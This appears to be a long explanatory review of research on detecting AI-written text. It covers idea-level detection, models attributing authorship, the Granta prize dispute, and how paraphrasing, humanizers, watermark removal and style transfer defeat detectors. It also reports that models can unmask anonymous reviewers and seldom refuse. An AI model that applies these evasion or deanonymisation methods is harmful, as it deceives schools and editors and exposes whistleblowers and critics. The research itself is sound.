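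In Doru's study, when participants identified the source correctly, they had given the students' papers higher marks for style, logic and scientific quality. Many of those who got it wrong said afterwards that they had underestimated the students or overestimated ChatGPT. One reader in Akpinar and colleagues' study was sure that an AI abstract was "written by a well educated researcher" because it explained the problem so clearly.

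But as in the study of moral judgements by Garcia and colleagues, the ratings can't show whether the opinion or the guess about authorship came first. To find out, researchers would have to collect the ratings before mentioning AI.

Other results show that readers can think highly of a text and still recognise it as a machine's. All six coaches thought the AI plan suited the beginner better, so all six would have been wrong if they had credited the better plan to a person. In one group of 80 readers in the study by Cun and colleagues, 25 gave the AI text the higher score for logic, but 93% of the group correctly identified the AI text, including at least 19 of those 25. Everyone read the same pair of texts, so the 93% may reflect one unusually recognisable text. How good the urologists thought an abstract was had little to do with whether they identified its source.

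Readers may also associate different strengths with people and machines. Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, asked 50 people to describe software they wanted, then gave each of them two lists of requirements, one by GPT-4 and one by a freelance specialist. Participants rated how well each list matched their idea, giving an average of 8.5 out of 10 to lists they believed were human and 7.4 to those they believed were AI-generated. But they tended to attribute a list to AI if it seemed fully complete.

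Moral judgements show a similar split. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an experiment in which people found GPT-4's moral evaluations more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but could recognise them by their lack of emotional engagement. The quality explanation therefore probably holds for qualities readers consider human, such as empathy or understanding what someone wants. It holds less well for thoroughness and clear organisation, which many people now expect from a machine.

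### Separating the argument from its wording

Several of these experiments gave subject experts little chance to use their knowledge, because the ideas in every text came from people. The urology abstracts all reported the same human research, although each model selected which findings to emphasise. The machine-learning abstracts also described papers written by people.

In *The detectability paradox*, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026) used one model to extract the facts from a doctor's report and another to write a new report from those facts. Nine physicians and medical trainees each judged 100 reports and were right 60% of the time. A detector trained on the same kinds of report scored 98%. The doctors' and models' reports differed mainly in wording, so medical knowledge was of little use and a trained detector had the advantage.

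Tests in which the model had to supply the content itself have produced mixed results:

- In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, assessors read essay-style answers to medical school questions. They identified the source of 36 out of 68 (53%), including 9 of the 20 AI answers. On most questions, the AI answers scored at least as well as the students'.
- In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 clinical educators each read four reflections on clinical placements. They identified an average of 2.7 correctly, when guessing would give 2.
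- In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, nurse educators identified the author of exam questions 51.4% of the time. The researchers had refined and screened the AI questions first, so part of the thinking behind them was human.

The medical school answers are probably the closest of the three to the reasoning a supervisor has to assess, and assessors did little better than guessing. But in all three studies the model supplied the wording as well as the ideas, so when experts identified the source correctly, we can't tell whether they recognised the reasoning or the phrasing.

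A better test would take arguments on the same question from specialists and a current model, and have one writer put them all into the same style. If experts could still identify the model's arguments, they would have to be using the claims, the steps or their order. None of these experiments rewrote the arguments this way. The Dennett experiment came closest, because the model had learned to write like Dennett, but it had also learned his opinions.

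## Who had the ideas: automatic detection beyond wording

The August 2026 dispute over Stanley Druckenmiller's opinion piece did not settle whose argument it was, because Pangram assessed only the prose. The article, "Let the Bond Market Speak", criticised US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for trying to hold down long-term interest rates. According to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He said that his name was on the piece and that it was his message.

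The *Wall Street Journal* editor Paul Gigot defended the piece by appealing to both the author's "original argument" and his "genuine opinion", which are different things. An investor who has long distrusted government intervention could ask a chatbot for the case against it, agree with every line and sign the result. That text would express the investor's genuine opinion even though the model produced the argument.

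Gigot holds his own staff to a stricter rule. "No letting AI draft a column or editorial," he wrote in a later column quoted by Talking Biz News. According to To Vima, he compared outside contributors to politicians and executives who use speechwriters, and doubted that editors could usefully question each contributor about using chatbots. Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, reports that the *Journal* did not tell readers Druckenmiller had used AI, even after he confirmed it.

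The *Financial Times* took a different view that month. It added a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, saying that AI had condensed his longer draft and that the newspaper's code forbids AI in the writing process. That rule applies to the wording, even if all the ideas were Hausmann's. A prose detector can help enforce it, but is little use for applying Gigot's standard, because it can give the same result whether a contributor supplied every point or none.

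The question also arises for writers who aren't billionaires. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that Pangram labelled 10 of 310 guest articles at three publications as at least 80% AI-generated, and another 40 as partly AI-generated. An editor who shares Gigot's view would want to know who came up with the arguments in those articles.

### How IdeaLens works

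Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens, which they released in October 2026, to answer that question. Their main obstacle was a lack of training data. Researchers can easily collect documents with labels for who wrote the prose, but nobody had a large collection with labels for who came up with the ideas. They kept the prose labels and removed the prose:

1. They took about a million English web documents of at least 500 words that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled entirely human or entirely AI. They assumed that whoever wrote all the words of a document had usually supplied its ideas too.
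2. Two of Google's Gemini models reduced each document to an outline, usually of 12 to 16 items. Each item has a discourse role, meaning the job a passage does (such as evidence, rebuttal or recommendation), and a short description of its content.
3. One of the Gemini models reworded every outline, because an outline can carry over phrases from the original.
4. The researchers trained a language model to predict the Pangram label from the reworded outline alone.
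5. They set the cutoff so that IdeaLens would flag 1% of 80,000 human documents that they had kept out of the training.

Druckenmiller's article becomes an outline of 17 items. It starts with an account of a Treasury announcement, followed by an evaluation that calls the policy a mistake and then a rebuttal of the Treasury's reasons. The rebuttal begins "Treasury's liquidity rationale is refuted by strong market participation". In the reworded version, the Treasury's justification "is undermined by stable trading conditions". The claim is still there, but most of the wording has changed. (Rewording is only for training. When IdeaLens judges a new document, it reads the outline as first extracted.)

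The researchers used Pangram 4 to check how much of the original style remained. In a sample of 500 human documents, it classed 98.7% of the full text as human, compared with 8.5% of the outline text and 0.3% of the reworded outline text. IdeaLens therefore had very little human style to learn from. They also trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text, using the same base model, documents and labels. Any difference between the two detectors should therefore come from using outlines instead of full text.

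This is close to the test that the research on subject experts lacked, with human and AI arguments in the same style, but here a program does the judging. On test documents, IdeaLens told them apart with an AUC of about 0.99. Shuffling the items did not change that figure, while the discourse roles without their content gave only 0.60. IdeaLens therefore relies on which points a document makes and hardly at all on their order. It may be a poor guide to who worked out the steps of an argument if both versions make the same claims.

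### Tests on documents of mixed origin

The researchers first tested what happens when a person plans a document and a model writes it. They started with 237 human documents and 263 AI documents, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models write new versions from six prompts, each containing more of the original plan than the last. For one restaurant review, the shortest prompt asked only for a blog post about a restaurant visit. The longest listed 15 points, starting with a contrast between people who dread winter and those who enjoy its fireplaces and comfort food.

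The table shows the share of the new documents that each detector flagged as AI.

| What the prompt contained | IdeaLens, human plans | IdeaLens, AI plans | Pangram 4, human plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document and broad subject | 94.9% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Genre, audience and tone as well | 91.1% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Main themes as well | 86.1% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Themes and the order of discourse roles | 78.9% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
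| Themes and the full outline | 23.6% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Full outline, with an instruction to add nothing | 6.8% | 98.5% | 92.4% |

A model wrote every word of these documents, so Pangram's flags were correct. IdeaLens responded to the source of the plan, and its flag rate fell most when the prompts began to include the actual points. The AI plans show that longer prompts alone don't explain the drop.

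The middle rows are probably closest to how people use chatbots. Someone who gives a model a theme and has it supply the supporting points has contributed an idea, but IdeaLens would still flag the result about 86% of the time. The last row is an unusually favourable test because its prompts were outlines of exactly the kind IdeaLens reads, whereas most people's notes would leave the model more to fill in.

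The researchers then tested the detectors on human documents that a model had polished, paraphrased or rewritten. Across 12 collections, IdeaLens labelled an average of 94.7% of these documents human, compared with 43.8% for Pangram 4. After a model made minor corrections to student essays, IdeaLens flagged 0.5% of them and Pangram flagged 54.6%. After a full rewrite that kept the content, IdeaLens flagged 2.6% and Pangram flagged 94.3%.

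IdeaLens did worse on some collections, flagging 14% of the texts that models had edited for the study by Shan and colleagues and 12% of one set of polished peer reviews. Its average false positive rate on reworded human documents was 5.3%, nearly nine times its rate on documents written entirely by people.

That rate matters to an editor who accepts AI prose but not AI ideas. Suppose a model wrote the text of 1,000 submissions and also supplied the ideas for 200 of them. IdeaLens flags about 91% of fully AI-generated documents, so it would flag about 182 of those 200. It would also flag about 42 of the 800 whose ideas came from their authors, so 19% of its flags would be wrong.

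In the reverse case, a person writes up a model's ideas. No suitable collection existed, so the researchers made one called TwiceTold. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 short stories. Seventeen computer science students and academics each received outlines of some of them and wrote the stories in their own words, without seeing the model's versions. They worked in person to reduce the chance that anyone would use AI.

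IdeaLens flagged 34 of the 50 human-written stories (68%), and Pangram 4 flagged four (8%). The researchers suspect that Pangram 4 flagged those four because of character names typical of AI fiction, such as Mara. In a separate collection of 1,345 stories by human authors, IdeaLens flagged only 0.1%, so it wasn't treating all fiction as AI-generated. Of the 16 stories IdeaLens missed in the original 50, 12 had fantasy or speculative elements, and the writers had generally added events or details of their own.

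With only 50 stories, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 79%. The range should perhaps be wider, since each writer contributed about three stories. The writers also kept 94% of the outline items, whereas a student who gets an argument from a chatbot may drop half of it and add something from a lecture. The test used only fiction, so it can't show how often IdeaLens would recognise a borrowed argument.

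### What makes ideas look AI-generated

Rajendhran and colleagues also examined 90,000 of IdeaLens's scores for single outline items to see which kinds of idea it associates with people and which with models. One difference was whether the details mattered. A human review of a Sony camera pointed out that the battery and memory card share a hatch that the user can't open while the camera is on a tripod, which could change a buyer's mind. An AI review of a speaker praised its "premium audio fidelity", a phrase that could describe almost any speaker.

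Some AI ideas also looked specific but weren't usable. One document's advice to software teams was to prepare for technical problems with "risk reduction strategies" and "Agile methodologies", with no explanation of how. Human writers more often gave a number and something to compare it to, or named a source readers could look up.

The AI ideas tended to go beyond the evidence and leave out drawbacks. One was that a new Kia car would "establish a permanent legacy", and another was that a MacBook was an ideal balance of everything a buyer might want. By contrast, one human idea was a dog owner's plan to take only the first level of a training certificate, because the nearest training centre was 250 miles away.

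These are tendencies, and a model could avoid many of them if its user supplied real observations or it could search for facts. A person writing advertising copy may well produce the same vague praise. But IdeaLens seems unlikely to flag wholly human writing, since it flagged only 0.01% of about 10,000 web pages from before ChatGPT and 0.4% of 3,909 essays by learners of English.

Several of the features are also common faults in arguments. If a report on a clinical trial exaggerates its evidence and ignores the side effects, the funder should send it back whether the ideas came from a person or a model.

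### What a flag can show about one author

IdeaLens also flagged the ideas in Druckenmiller's article, scoring them at 98.3%, above its cutoff of 86.3%. Rajendhran and colleagues report this in a footnote and add that the score isn't direct evidence of how he wrote the piece.

The score doesn't mean there is a 98.3% chance that the ideas came from AI, because a little over half of the documents IdeaLens was trained on were AI-generated, and the share among investors' opinion pieces may be quite different. The results for human plans are a better guide. They suggest that IdeaLens would be unlikely to flag the piece if Druckenmiller had dictated every point, but likely to flag it if he had supplied only the topic, or if he had supplied the main themes and the model had found the supporting points. The flag therefore doesn't rule out Gigot's view that the central argument was Druckenmiller's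 own.

Druckenmiller described accepting some suggestions and rejecting others, and IdeaLens has no label for such a mixture. The researchers note that chat logs can sometimes show who first made a point. Even then, it may be unclear who deserves credit after a person and a model have revised each other's ideas several times.

Some of the training labels may also be wrong. Pangram assessed only the prose, so documents labeled "human" may contain ideas that a person took from a model. The researchers didn't measure how much this affected the results. The outlines vary from one extraction to the next, which can change the classification. When the researchers extracted five outlines from each document, IdeaLens classified all five the same way for 94% of randomly chosen documents, but for only 52.5% of those near the cutoff.

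IdeaLens may also go out of date quickly. It caught 97% of stories by the older models in one collection, but only 51% to 79% of those by four models released after its training data ended. Pangram 4's detection rate did not fall on the newer stories.

### General-purpose models as readers

In December 2026, Desai and colleagues reported that some general-purpose models without special training could judge whether ideas came from AI better than IdeaLens could. They tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model received one document and a standard prompt, with no web access or writing samples. It had to list its observations with quotations, explain its reasoning and then estimate separately how much of the ideas and how much of the prose came from AI. An estimate of at least half counted as a verdict of AI.

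Ten of the models judged 36,427 documents from 24 collections, and all 72 judged a sample of 860. The table gives accuracy on the sample for some of the best models. The first two columns of figures weight the four combinations of human or AI ideas and human or AI prose equally.

| Model | Prose | Ideas | Ideas, in the 50 TwiceTold stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 98% |
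| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.4% | 90.0% | 72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 93.7% | 88.3% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | 87.0% | 64% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3% | 79.5% | 30% |
| IdeaLens | – | 86.3% | 68% |

Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 on ideas comes mainly from the 50 TwiceTold stories, a small set of fiction by 17 people. They account for 8.5 of the 9.6 points between the two models. The stories make up 6% of the sample but a quarter of the score for ideas. Fable 5.2 probably hadn't memorised them, since its training data ends in June 2026 and the researchers released the stories in October.

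One of those stories is about a lantern and a firefly. Fable 5.2 judged the story's ideas to be 90% AI, citing stock choices and a moral stated outright. It judged the prose to be human because of mistakes such as "mistook greatness with size", and in this case both verdicts were right.

Automatic detection has improved quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged both ideas and prose correctly for 27% of the sample, when guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.2 reached 59% in December 2025, and Fable 5.2 reached 91% in November 2026. The best model with publicly available weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 63%.

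False positives were rare for both ideas and prose. On 9,687 English documents by people, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one for prose and none for ideas, while IdeaLens wrongly flagged about 20 for ideas. Fable 5.2 was too expensive to run on the full collection. It flagged none of the human documents in the sample, but there were only 229, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 1%.

The rates may be higher on new writing. The researchers also tested 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released, and the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram had labelled human. Nobody knows who really wrote these articles, so some of the flags may have been correct.

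Unlike a bare score, the models' explanations give a moderator something to check, but they may not show what decided the verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was older than language models. Yet when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of its verdicts on ideas or on prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. The model probably didn't depend on the dates it cited.

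Bradley Emi of Pangram is a co-author of the study. Jenna Russell, an author of both this study and the IdeaLens paper, is also a research scientist at Pangram, according to Scroll.in. Pangram gave both projects free credits. The main result hardly helps the company, since it suggests that customers could get similar accuracy from GPT-6.1 Sol at about a fourteenth of the price. But the researchers relied on Pangram to decide which of the recent news articles were human-written, so any mistakes it made would affect that test.

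### Naming the company behind a text

Desai and colleagues also prompted five models to identify which model had written each of a set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The texts came from 34 models made by 11 companies. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified the right company for at least 97% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They associated OpenAI's models with hedged claims and aphorisms, Anthropic's with dry wit and quiet endings, and Google's with clichés and invented quotations.

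The three models did much worse on texts from the other eight companies, where even Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time. They attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older model's output and the new model picks up the older one's style. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude.

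Fable 5.2 also identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. An investigator could therefore get a useful clue about which company's records to request, but not about which model version.

### The Granta dispute

A literary magazine had already asked a chatbot to settle a question of authorship, and many people had mocked it. In May 2026, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize named "The Serpent in the Grove", by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago, its Caribbean winner. The competition had received 7,806 entries, according to Newswav. The magazine *Granta* published the story on 12 May.

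The writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi then pointed to passages that he considered typical of ChatGPT. On 18 May, Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, posted that the winner looked like "a 100% AI generated story" (reproduced in Global Voices, 2026). He had run the story through Pangram "off a hunch" (The Week, *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*). Nazir denied using AI and said that childhood memories had inspired the story. All entrants had to confirm that their work was their own and written without AI assistance.

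*Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story. *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said the judges might have rewarded AI plagiarism, but that "perhaps we never will know", according to *Doubts Raised Over Winner of Short Story Prize*. After a month-long review, the Commonwealth Foundation, which awards the prize, cleared all five regional winners. It admitted that its methods for checking originality could improve, Brittle Paper (2026) reports. Nazir's story went on to win the overall prize.

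Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was "not naive, but just a few months early". Their results support asking a model, at least a newer one. But average accuracy can't show whether the model was right about this story, or whether Pangram was, and Pangram's result conflicts with the Foundation's finding.

Pangram rarely flags human writing, and Russell told reporters that no stories from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. But there are only five regional winners a year, so that check may have covered only a few dozen stories, which is too few to establish a very low error rate for this kind of fiction.

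### Naming anonymous writers

The same method can identify human authors. Desai and colleagues changed the prompt slightly and asked models to name the person who wrote a text, again with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. One test used 15,136 anonymous reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public, so no model could have memorised them. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

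Hal Daumé III, a co-author who helped run the 2020 conference, carried out this test himself with approval from his university's ethics board. He didn't share the reviews with the other researchers. The model providers received the text of each review but not the reviewer's identity.

Fable 5.2's success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing it had probably seen. On Reddit, it named the account behind 31% of recent comments. The share rose to 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and fell to 2% for those who hadn't posted there at all. It correctly attributed 4% of stories by authors without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings.

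The models identified authors by both content and style. In published peer reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. It recognised a new story by Joyce Carol Oates from her clipped sentences and subject matter together. Opus 5.5 named an author of a research paper 12% of the time from a few topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

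An overall accuracy of 55% may understate the danger to anonymity, because Fable 5.2 also reports its confidence in each answer. On the public texts, answers with a confidence of at least 25% were right 87% of the time, so someone trying to unmask a critic could ignore the rest. They could also narrow the search by giving the model a list of candidates. When the researchers gave it ICML's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

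Models seldom refuse to do this. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's programming interface, but for 323 through Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, so developers could evidently make refusals more common. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them.

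A whistleblower or a critical reviewer may have good reason to stay anonymous, and AI prose gives them some protection. Among published reviews that Pangram labelled AI-generated, the models correctly identified the author only 1% to 4% of the time. When Gemini 4 Argon reworded a set of private reviews to hide the writers' style, the share that Opus 5.5 and Argon could match to their writers fell from about 41% to 15%. A conference that requires reviewers to write in their own words therefore makes them easier to identify.

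## How paraphrasing and style transfer weaken detection

Paraphrasing can hide a model's part in a text because it keeps the meaning but can change the wording. Detectors and practised readers both rely heavily on wording, such as how predictable the words are or how often "crucial" turns up. For example, a model might write, "Regular maintenance plays a crucial role in ensuring the longevity of bridges," where an engineer might write, "Bridges last longer if someone looks after them." The two sentences make the same claim but differ in nearly everything a detector could measure.

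Rewording weakens detection when it makes the features that detection relies on more like those of human writing. It doesn't always do this, because the rewording program is usually another language model, whose output has its own patterns. Rewording also preserves the content, so detectors that analyze ideas often still work on reworded text.

### A ceiling for any detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on how well even the best possible detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV compares all the texts that people might write in some setting, such as essays for one course, with all the texts that a model might write there. A simple test for telling them apart is whether a text contains a semicolon. If 60% of the AI texts do and 45% of the human ones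 do, the difference is 0.15. TV is the largest difference that any pass-or-fail test could produce, however complicated. It is 0 if people and the model write exactly the same texts equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

A detector is one such test, so its true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

A true positive rate can't exceed 1 either. Averaging this limit over every false positive rate from 0 to 1 gives a ceiling for the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one (many papers call it AUROC):

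AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the upper bound on AUC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If TV is 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best detector may not reach these bounds. For example, if human and AI texts have scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier calculations, the best possible AUCs are about 0.64 and 0.57.

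The first formula is more useful for an official who may accuse someone. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% of them at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, so human and AI writing would have to overlap very little.

Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of AI texts with almost no false positives in the tests by Desai and colleagues, so TV on those benchmarks must be at least about 0.97. Sadasivan and colleagues expected more advanced models to write more like people, and they found that TV shrank as models grew, both in simulated data and in versions of GPT-2. But today's chatbots are also trained to behave as assistants, which may give their writing a distinctive style. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports that text from base models, which haven't had that training, looks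 human to commercial detectors. The detectors may therefore be responding mainly to the style that assistant training produces.

So far, the bound has not prevented detectors from identifying ordinary chatbot output. It matters more when someone deliberately makes a model's text resemble human writing. The theorem holds for any two sources of text, including one person's writing and the output of a model trained to copy that person. However, a poor result from an existing detector doesn't prove that TV is small, because a better detector might tell the texts apart.

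### More texts from the same source

The limit that a low total variation distance (TV) places on detection applies to judgements based on one text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that having several texts from the same source can restore detection, as long as some difference between human and model text remains. Small differences add up, just as a slight bias in a coin is hard to spot after ten tosses but easy after ten thousand. The number of texts needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

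In the bell-curve illustration, the curves for human and AI sources are √*n* times as far apart with *n* independent texts as with one. The table shows the results for a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1.

| Texts from the source | Best possible AUC | AI sources caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 57% |
| 400 | over 0.99 | over 99% |

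If the total variation distance (TV) were 0.2, about 25 texts would allow detection as accurate as 100 do here. Even with an AUC of 0.96, a moderator who had 100 posts from each account and allowed 1% false positives would miss 43% of the AI accounts.

This calculation assumes that all the texts come from the same source and that each provides independent evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to related texts, such as posts on one topic, but a detector then needs more of them. An account whose owner writes some posts and has a model write the rest violates the assumption of a single source. Even where the assumptions hold, the result helps a moderator who can collect hundreds of posts much more than a lecturer with one essay.

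Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly with models that are now old. In one, a simple detector's AUC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. Based on the bell curves, two texts should give only about 0.81, so the way the researchers built the pairs may have contributed to the increase. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still did better on longer passages than on shorter ones.

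### The uneven effects of simple rewording

How much paraphrasing weakens detection depends partly on the detector. Sadasivan and colleagues used a small program to reword GPT-2's news articles one sentence at a time. The AUC of DetectGPT, which checks whether a text is at a local peak of probability, fell from 0.965 to 0.598. At a false positive rate of 1%, a network that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2's writing caught 100% of the original articles and about 92% of the reworded ones. Swapping words can easily move a text off a peak of probability, but a trained network can probably use other features.

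The researchers also tested watermarking, in which a developer makes a model favour certain words according to a secret rule. A program with access to the rule can later count those words. Watermarking is designed to give AI text a large total variation distance from human text, but the difference is entirely in the choice of words, so another model can remove it by rewording the text. Repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. However, paraphrasing did not always preserve the content well. Hired raters gave high marks for content preservation to only about 70% of the passages reworded by one paraphrasing program.

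In March 2026, Baidya and colleagues published tests of five trained detectors on reworded answers. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, lightly rewrite 200 AI answers from each of two collections. The model then rewrote the results more heavily to remove patterns typical of AI writing. The table covers the ChatGPT collection, whose answers they compared with 200 human answers.

| Detector | AUC, original | AUC, light rewriting | AUC, heavy rewriting | Caught, original | Caught, heavy rewriting |
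|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 | 100% | 87% |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 | 100% | 91% |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 | 100% | 89% |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 | 99.5% | 67.5% |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 100% | 91% |

Across both collections, light rewriting made AI answers easier to separate from human ones in nine of the ten tests, though some of the gains were tiny. Baidya and colleagues write that this happened "without exception", but DistilBERT's AUC in the table fell from 0.990 to 0.951. The researchers attribute the gains to the small model adding its own patterns to ChatGPT's, which left more signs of AI in the answers.

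Heavy rewriting reduced detection more, especially for DistilBERT, whose detection rate fell from 99.5% to 67.5%. The other detection rates make the detectors look more accurate than they were. ELECTRA still caught 89% of the heavily rewritten answers, but it gave the human answers an average score of 0.41, and anything above 0.5 counted as AI, so it must have flagged many of them too. All the original AI answers came from old models, and a stronger rewriter might have evaded detection more often.

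Other tests with small models support the idea that a rewriter can leave its own traces. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) used Mistral 7B to "humanize" machine-written texts three times. A detector still flagged 95% of them. Verb variety, already higher than in human writing, rose further, and only 13.1% of the events in the original texts survived.

The effect of paraphrasing on detection also depends on whose writing is paraphrased. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes a test with 100 human and 100 machine texts, which Fast-DetectGPT separated with an AUC of 0.95. Paraphrasing only the machine texts gave an AUC of 0.96. Paraphrasing the human texts as well lowered it to 0.81, because both groups now had the paraphraser's wording. A university faces a similar situation if honest students also use a model to polish their essays.

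Detectors that measure predictability are especially likely to miss human writing that a model has reworded. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which, at a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91–94% of text that a model had written directly, but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. *ARB* (2026), which presents that benchmark, also cites a test in which trained networks' accuracy fell by 12 to 13 percentage points on ChatGPT answers that researchers had translated, summarised or paraphrased.

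### How detectors have adapted

Developers now include reworded text when they train detectors. DAMAGE, a 2025 study by Elyas Masrour and two of Pangram's developers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, examined 19 humanizers, which are tools that make model-written text read as if a person wrote it. The study then trained a detector to withstand them. In their audit later that year, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still missed few texts altered with one humanizer, while GPTZero and OriginalityAI missed more.

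That advantage may not last when a new humanizer appears. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of AI rewrites processed by a newer commercial humanizer. The humanizer's seller offers a refund if a detector flags the result, and also advertises its own detector as over 99% accurate.

In the same study, a model lightly edited human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64–80% of these and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. A university relying on either detector could therefore question a student who openly used a model to tidy her grammar and miss one who paid to disguise an essay written entirely by AI.

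Graded labels are meant to help with the first of these problems. Pangram 3.0 introduced separate classes for lightly and moderately AI-assisted text, and GPTZero distinguishes mixed or lightly edited text from pure AI text. An institution that allows polishing can ignore the lighter grades. The labels help only if the detector picks up the model's wording, so they offer little protection against a good humanizer.

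Detectors can also look for traits of style that remain after paraphrasing. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) describes a detector that compares a suspicious text with known examples of machine writing. It uses a measure of style that researchers developed to tell human authors apart, and this measure captures finer differences than whether a text is formal or casual. Machine-written Reddit comments kept a recognisable style even after a program had reworded them.

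A developer could also store everything its model writes and search the store for passages with the same meaning. Sadasivan and colleagues found that such a system recognised almost all of a model's passages after one round of paraphrasing, but fewer than 60% after five. Storing people's conversations also raises privacy concerns, and it can lead to a new kind of false accusation. If anyone asks the model to paraphrase an essay that a student wrote unaided, the store will contain a close match for the student's work.

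General-purpose models have improved too, but reworded human text remains difficult for them. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the prose as AI in 96.5% of documents that a model had written from scratch, and in 81.2% of documents in which a model had written up, reworded or polished a person's ideas. On the second group, the other leading closed models scored between 77% and 81%, and the four open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between 51% and 62%. Part of this gap reflects the researchers' strict definition of AI prose.

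### Copying one author's style

Ordinary paraphrasing often replaces one model's habits with another's, but style transfer can replace them with a person's by imitating a chosen author or kind of writing. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), researchers trained models to shift their writing style, and detectors lost 5 to 35 percentage points of performance. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) had Gemini rewrite AI answers in the manner of 55 named writers, and one detector's median score fell from 100% to 0%. But the rewrites were about four times as long as the originals, and the study included no plain rewrites for comparison.

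The best evidence comes from an experiment on literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

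The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. The training material excluded the passages that the writers and models had to recreate, and the results contained little of the authors' original wording.

The readers were the 28 writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online. No writer judged their own work. Each reader saw a human passage and an AI passage without being told which was which. Some chose the better-written one. Others also saw the real author's passage and chose which of the two was closer to it in style.

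| Readers and question | AI passage chosen, prompted models | AI passage chosen, fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| MFA writers, quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers, style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General readers, quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The figures in brackets are the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. They exaggerate the preferences if read as ordinary odds, because each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 8.16 is about 2.9, so readers chose the AI passage about 2.9 times for every time they chose the human one, or 74% of the time. The percentages for prompted models come from the same conversion.

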